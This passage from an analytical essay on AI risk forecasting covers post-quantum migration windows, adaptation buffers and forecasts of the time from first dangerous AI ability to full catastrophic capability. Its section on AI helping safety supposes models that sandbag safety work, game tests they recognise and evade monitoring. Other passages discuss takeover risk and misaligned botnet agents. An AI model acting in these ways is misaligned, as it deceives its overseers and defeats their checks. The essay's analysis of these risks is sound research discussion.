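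This was the easy part because a few companies control most browsers and large websites and can update them on their own. Cloudflare did not begin its main push on post-quantum authentication, which proves who is at the other end of a connection, until 2025. The NSA warns that some devices have cryptography built into their hardware that may never be updatable, so owners would have to replace the whole device.

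Official deadlines are years away. An American order from June 2026 requires agencies to move their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). Under British guidance, large organisations should have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035. A four-month head start makes little difference to a migration with a deadline nine years away.

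Encrypted messages also need protection for longer than software does. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data so that they can read it once they have the means. A message sent just before the migration ends stays at risk for as long as its contents need to remain secret. If that time is $L$, and the head start runs from the beginning of the migration until attackers can break the old encryption, the window becomes

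$$W = D + L - H$$

Suppose the migration takes nine years, medical records have to stay secret for ten, and attackers need 14 years to develop the attack. The migration finishes five years before the attack exists, but the last records sent under the old system are still exposed for the final five years that they need to stay secret. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a similar rule for deciding when to worry about quantum computers.

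AI could also weaken the new defence while people are still installing it, and Anthropic's papers are a mild example. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the review group therefore recommends combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA also wants new equipment to have enough spare memory and processing power to switch algorithms later. That costs more now, but it makes the next replacement faster to deploy.

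### Adaptation buffers

Defenders can start preparing before anyone has the dangerous ability if they foresee it. Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer", which Wiblin's summary of their interview defines as the time between foreseeing a dangerous capability and its widespread availability. It is longer than the head start in the window formula, which begins only when defenders get the ability themselves.

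Suppose a defence takes 24 months to deploy, and open-weight models gain an ability four months after the best models do. If people start work on the defence when the ability first appears, the window is 20 months. If they foresee the ability and start a year earlier, the window shrinks to eight months.

Toner would rather use this time to adapt than try to stop dangerous models from spreading. For misuse risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons, she thinks prevention is bound to fail and would require authoritarian oversight. She also worries that keeping AI in a few hands would concentrate too much power. But she wants developers to keep their most advanced systems closed at least initially, so that people can study and reduce the new risks. These temporary restrictions lengthen the buffer for adaptation.

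A buffer is useful only if people recognise the danger and prepare for the right threat. The Allies barely used their warning before the German attack of 1940, and the bomber defences of the early 1950s could not stop missiles. If a weakness in AI disappears with as little warning as Mollick expects, the buffer may be barely longer than the open-weight lag.

For some dangers there may be no good defence, however long the buffer lasts. A defence that works well against one virus may also do nothing against another. In such cases, the argument for preventing the spread of dangerous models is stronger than it is in cyber, where defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it. Toner would presumably reply that prevention will fail anyway, so society needs whatever partial protection it can get.

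### Advancing defence early

Toner also argues that uneven progress is a reason to push defensive uses of AI now. Biodefence, cyberdefence and safety research could end up among the things AI is worst at unless somebody works on them deliberately. Waiting for better models before working hard on these uses might make sense if AI improved evenly.

A defensive project that would take 12 months with today's AI could be done in ten by waiting six months for a model that makes the work three times as fast. But if the new model improves at everything except this kind of work, waiting means the project takes 18 months. Starting now avoids that risk, and it may also produce the data and tests that developers need to make the next model better at defence.

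Her argument depends on whether people can advance defensive abilities separately from offensive ones. This should be possible in Epoch AI's contingent world, but in the deep world, where all abilities rise together, a push on defence would either achieve little or improve attack as well. In either world, a model trained to find flaws for defenders is also useful to attackers. It is safer to work on defences that attackers gain little from, such as faster software patching, programming languages that rule out common kinds of flaws, and better air filtration.

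### AI that helps with its own safety

Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* (2025) applies similar reasoning to safety research. He hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI is capable enough to improve safety a great deal but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. AI could help to design training methods, test models for hidden goals, improve computer security and monitor other AI systems. Better precautions would let people use stronger AI safely, so good safety work could lengthen the period.

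The time available depends on what else people do with the same AI. Suppose the period would last 18 months at the current pace and AI makes safety research three times as fast. Researchers would then do 54 months' worth of work. If AI also doubles the pace of progress towards dangerous systems, the period lasts nine months and they do only 27 months' worth. A company that uses most of its AI to make models more capable may therefore reach the end of the period with little safety research done.

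There might be no period when AI can solve the hardest safety problems but is not yet dangerous, because solving them may require dangerous levels of skill at planning, deception or hacking. Uneven abilities make it hard to predict whether the helpful or the dangerous ones will arrive first. Computers can check whether a new training method raises a test score more easily than whether a theory of alignment is right, so AI may bring danger closer by speeding up capabilities research before it helps much with safety research.

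Carlsmith also considers whether people can trust the results. They may not be able to tell a good safety proposal from a convincing bad one, especially if it concerns systems stronger than any they can test. A model with its own goals could do excellent work on making AI more capable while deliberately doing poor work on safety. Researchers can partly guard against this by giving models tasks with known answers, but a model that recognises these tests could do good work only on them.

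These objections matter less for work that people can easily check. If an AI reports a hole in the software that monitors other models, a person can try the attack and see whether it works. Toner sees persistent unevenness as a good sign for using some AI systems to constrain and monitor untrusted ones. A model that is excellent at reading logs but poor at planning a takeover would suit that job. But a company could come to rely on such a monitor and not notice when the monitored models learn to get around it.

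## Forecasts of the interval from first danger to full combination

The interval between the first dangerous ability and the last affects how much people can prepare. The best-known forecasts estimate slightly different things, either the date of one milestone or the time AI will take to go from doing some human work to doing all of it. The last milestone is usually superintelligence, which would presumably have every ability in the full catastrophic combination. A weaker system might have them all too, so the forecast end dates may be too late.

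The interval has arguably begun. OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in biology on 17 July 2025. If that counts as the first danger, only the end date is still uncertain. If OpenAI's caution led it to do so 11 months early, as Anthropic's apparently did, every interval counted from that date is 11 months too long.

### Forecasts of how long the change takes

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modelled how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. His central estimate was about three years, followed by significantly superhuman AI within another year.

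The model places every AI system on a scale of effective compute. Davidson guessed that the second system would need between ten and a billion times as much as the first, with the most weight around 10,000 times. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes four years. In the model, AI also attracts investment and helps with its own development, which shortens that time.

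Davidson's rough example shows how strong that help could become. It assumes that doubling the quality of AI software takes four million years of human research by the time AI can do the work, and that a developer can run 100 million AI researchers. They would finish within weeks if they could all work at once. But some experiments depend on the results of others, and researchers need chips that take time to manufacture. The model therefore lets a few slow tasks delay the rest, and it bases the size of this effect on economic studies of similar cases.

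One weakness of the model as a forecast of danger is that it puts all ability on one scale, a problem Toner also sees in Aschenbrenner's chart. A system that can do 20% of jobs might already be an excellent hacker, or it might be harmless, depending on which jobs they are.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts the time between more specific milestones. The same group produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and quickly becomes superintelligent. The model starts with the "Automated Coder", which the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It ends with AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) gives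 the representative dates as May 2031 and July 2034, a little over three years apart.

### Intervals implied by two dates

Other forecasts give two dates but little detail about the time between them. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the group's original scenario had AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and reaching superintelligence by early 2028. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), a summary of an interview with Ryan Greenblatt, has full automation of AI research potentially arriving in 2030–31 and superintelligence in 2032–33.

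Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, asks when "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system" will arrive. In late July 2026 the median dates were August 2028 and October 2032, each from roughly 1,800 or more forecasters. The second question also requires a robot to assemble a model car, so part of the roughly four-year gap may reflect slow progress in robotics.

| Forecast | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Time between them | Time from July 2025 to the later one |
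|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Human-level AI, mid-2027 | Superintelligence, early 2028 | Under a year | About 2.5 years |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated Coder, May 2031 | Superintelligence, July 2034 | 3.2 years | 9 years |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI, August 2028 | First general AI system, October 2032 | 4.1 years | 7.2 years |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | Automated AI research, 2030–31 | Superintelligence, 2032–33 | About 2 years | 7 to 8 years |

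The last column comes closer to measuring the interval from first danger to full combination, and most of its figures are much larger. By the time AI can do all coding or AI research, several dangerous abilities will probably have existed for years. In the original AI 2027 scenario, for example, the final stage takes less than a year, but it starts about two years after OpenAI's first High rating.

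Subtracting one median from another can also give the wrong interval. Suppose there are three equally likely futures:

| | First system | Second system | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
| Future B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Future C | 2033 | 2034 | 1 year |
| Median | 2028 | 2032 | 1 year |

The median dates are four years apart, but the median interval is one year, because the median date for each system comes from a different possible future. The gap between the average dates does equal the average interval, which here is two years and four months. The Metaculus dates are also hard to compare because different people may have answered the two questions. To find out what interval forecasters expect, someone would have to ask them directly.

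### Warnings about a single harm

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to 12 months AI agents could take over large parts of the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that is hard to get rid of. Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that he had in mind agents misaligned like those in the Hugging Face attack but more capable, and that he thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

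That would be an extreme harm by the standard of Shevlane and colleagues, but the agents would need only hacking and some form of self-replication, not the ability to design a virus or win over a government. People could presumably rebuild the network afterwards. Amodei's warning therefore concerns one partial threshold. If he is right, sustained replication could arrive within about a year of OpenAI's Critical rating for cyber, which is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's forecast for small replicators.

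Amodei described a possibility without estimating its likelihood. Rai also describes a survey from July in which 272 experts assessed the risks of AI. They gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical precautions. The survey's definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, so the botnet would count if it did as much damage as Amodei fears. The experts' figure may therefore be of very little use for judging the risk of a catastrophe from which people could not recover.

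### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect the interval to end much sooner. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the AI Futures Project's new forecasts. All its forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which can take over AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously put his median at around 2030. The forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

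If AI that can do all white-collar work is used as a proxy for the full combination, those forecasters see a roughly even chance that the interval, starting in July 2025, will last less than two and a half years. The group's model from the previous December implied an interval of nine years.

Paul Christiano gave similar warnings that month. In his lecture, printed in Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and meaningful risk within six to 12 months. The next day he said six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), which suggests that the ranges are rough. Christiano says he has no quantitative model and that any number is a subjective opinion.

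He was more specific in an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). He thinks there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He puts the risk of losing control in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers go at full speed.

The risk of takeover is lower than one-third because a system able to take over might not try. Christiano compares the chance of a takeover on the fastest path to a coin flip. Half of one-third is about 17%, which roughly fits his "significantly more than a 10% risk". The one-third is the relevant number for the length of the interval, since the full combination exists once a system could take over, whether or not it tries.

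Christiano's forecasts had risen quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he gave catastrophic loss of control a 4% chance within a year and 15% within three. He also raised, from 50% to about two-thirds, his estimate of the chance that progress will keep accelerating, partly because of METR's findings and a test in which AI does freelance jobs of about ten hours each. AI did under 2% of those jobs acceptably a year earlier and now does around 40%.

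He was also alarmed by October's advances in mathematics, which he considers larger than those of the whole previous decade. He thinks machine learning could advance similarly because it resembles mathematics in some ways. He acknowledges that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but companies are putting far more money and attention into it.

Many people who worry about AI takeover expect it later. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a consensus among them that it is years rather than months away. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and thinks some people are overreacting. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* summarizes Patel's latest essay as predicting that AI will at least match the best human experts in every field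 by 2030. If that happened at the start of 2030, the interval from July 2025 would be about four and a half years.

### How far apart the dates should fall

A forecaster who expects all the dangerous abilities to arrive at the same time should still expect a gap between the first and the last. Suppose the forecaster gives four abilities the same expected date, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of two years, so that each has about a two-thirds chance of arriving within two years of that date. Subtracting the expected dates gives an interval of zero, but the four abilities would almost certainly not all arrive on the same day.

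Some errors affect every ability. If chips improve faster than expected, for instance, all four may come early. Other errors affect only one, such as an unexpected difficulty in laboratory work. The arrival date of ability $i$ is then

$$T_i = m + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,S + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,E_i\right)$$

Here $m$ is the expected date, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors for any two abilities. The shared error $S$ and the error $E_i$ specific to each ability $i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one.

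The shared error moves every date by the same amount, so it has no effect on the time between the first and the last. Only the specific errors matter, and the expected interval for $n$ abilities is

$$E[\max T_i - \min T_i] = d_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $d_n$ is the average distance between the highest and lowest of $n$ independent draws from that same distribution. For four draws it is about 2.06. With no correlation, the expected interval is therefore $2.06 \times 2$, or about 4.1 years. At a correlation of 0.8, it is $2.06 \times 2 \times \sqrt{0.2}$, or about 1.8 years.

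| Abilities | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 3 | 3.4 years | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 5 | 4.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |

These are averages, and the actual interval could be much shorter. The chance that all four abilities arrive within a year of one another is about one in seven at a correlation of 0.8 and under 2% with no correlation.

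Adding abilities to the full combination lengthens the expected interval, so people who disagree about which ones to include will disagree about the interval even if they agree on when each will arrive. The interval is also longer when the abilities are expected at different dates, for example because one danger requires much longer tasks than another.

$\rho$ measures whether forecasters are wrong about two dates in the same direction, so Epoch's correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks does not indicate its value. $\rho$ is very hard to estimate from experience because each ability arrives only once. It is probably well above zero, since both dates depend on the general speed of progress, which is very uncertain.

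### What would shorten or lengthen the interval

Automating AI research could make several later abilities arrive sooner and closer together. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast summary, Greenblatt argues that automation could fit four to five years of progress into one. Suppose three abilities are one, two and four years away at the present pace, and AI research becomes automated when the first arrives. If progress then became four times as fast, the second ability would arrive 15 months from now and the third 21 months from now. The interval between the first and the last would shrink from three years to nine months.

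If the third ability requires laboratory practice that faster AI research does not speed up, it would still take four years. The interval would remain three years, although the first two abilities would arrive only three months apart. People might then see very fast change followed by a long wait for the last ability.

Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when automation makes each new model arrive sooner, developers have less time to check that the current one is safe. Even a nine-month interval might therefore be less useful than it would be today.

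Some physical limits slow AI progress as a whole. 一色 explains that the December 2025 model allows for electricity shortages, delays in building data centres and a limited supply of chips. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* quotes Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, who pointed to real-world inertia in comments to The Guardian. He also said that many people had pushed their forecasts back over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, and that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like AI 2027 to come true.

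Persuasion may be one of the skills that lag. In November 2026 Mowshowitz judged that it had improved little that year compared with AI's other abilities. He guesses that models learned the tactics that work in a single conversation early on, and that doing better requires a leap to something harder. AI companies are also trying not to make their models more manipulative. AI already beats expert debaters in short chats, so a lag in persuasion would lengthen the interval only if the full combination requires lasting political influence or something similar.

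A deliberate slowdown would also lengthen the interval, because the first dangerous abilities already exist and a pause in frontier development would delay only those still to come. Christiano wants such a pause, but Mowshowitz also quotes his worry that someone could steal a powerful model while its developer was holding it back. If the thief kept developing the model, the pause would delay the remaining abilities by much less.

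### Assumptions and past accuracy

Much of the disagreement comes from forecasters using different companies' data. METR studied Anthropic, while Naam bases his scepticism on data from OpenAI and Google and uses hardly any from Anthropic, which has not published enough detail. Both could be right, because Anthropic may have accelerated on well-defined tasks while AI's ability to do messy work improved much more slowly. Abilities such as sustained self-replication look more like messy work, so Naam's evidence is especially relevant to the end of the interval.

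Agreement among the alarmed forecasters also counts for less than it would if they were more independent and had studied different evidence. Most of them cite the same METR report, and Mother Jones notes that they belong to a small community in which, for example, Christiano is married to METR's Ajeya Cotra.

Their past errors go in both directions:

- Davidson's central scenario had human-level AI arriving around 2043, with a surge of investment in AI only from about 2034. The surge came much sooner. His three-year estimate could still turn out right, because a model can be wrong about when a change starts and right about how long it takes.
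- Christiano says the clearest mistake in his record is that AI moved much faster than he anticipated. In 2023, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040 to AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that collects its energy.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote a forecast in 2021 that got much of the next few years right. *Introducing AI 2027*, by a volunteer on his project, lists a few misses, including a wave of AI propaganda that never came.
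- Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) considers the prediction clearly wrong.

Kokotajlo's error about the propaganda wave is the most instructive of these for forecasting the interval, because he was broadly right about the pace of AI but wrong about one of the harms. A forecaster can predict general progress well and still misjudge when a particular danger will appear.

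His group has also revised its forecasts repeatedly. By December 2025 it had pushed its forecast for full automation of coding several years later. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo moved his own median from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog says that in August he put the chance of AI outperforming top experts by the end of 2027 at 23%, down from 25%. Three months later the group's range was 35–65%. He had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that changed his mind.

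Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but swings this large show how sensitive the end date is to a few measurements. If METR's 1.9 turned out to be 1.3, some of the November forecasts would presumably move back again.

Sceptics of fast progress have also had to revise their views. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 was unlikely to come true. The organisation's later *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that two successive rounds of new models had exceeded its author's expectations. The surprises were mostly in software tasks that are easy to check, so neither piece settles when the full combination will arrive.

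Nobody can yet score a forecast of the whole interval, because the interval has not ended. Even a good forecast may look bad in the meantime. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* points out that events should come later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median half the time, and advises people to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for a fairly normal 2029. If the AI Futures Project is right that there is a 35–65% chance of AI being able to do all white-collar work by the end of 2027, the chance that it won't be able to is also 35–65%.
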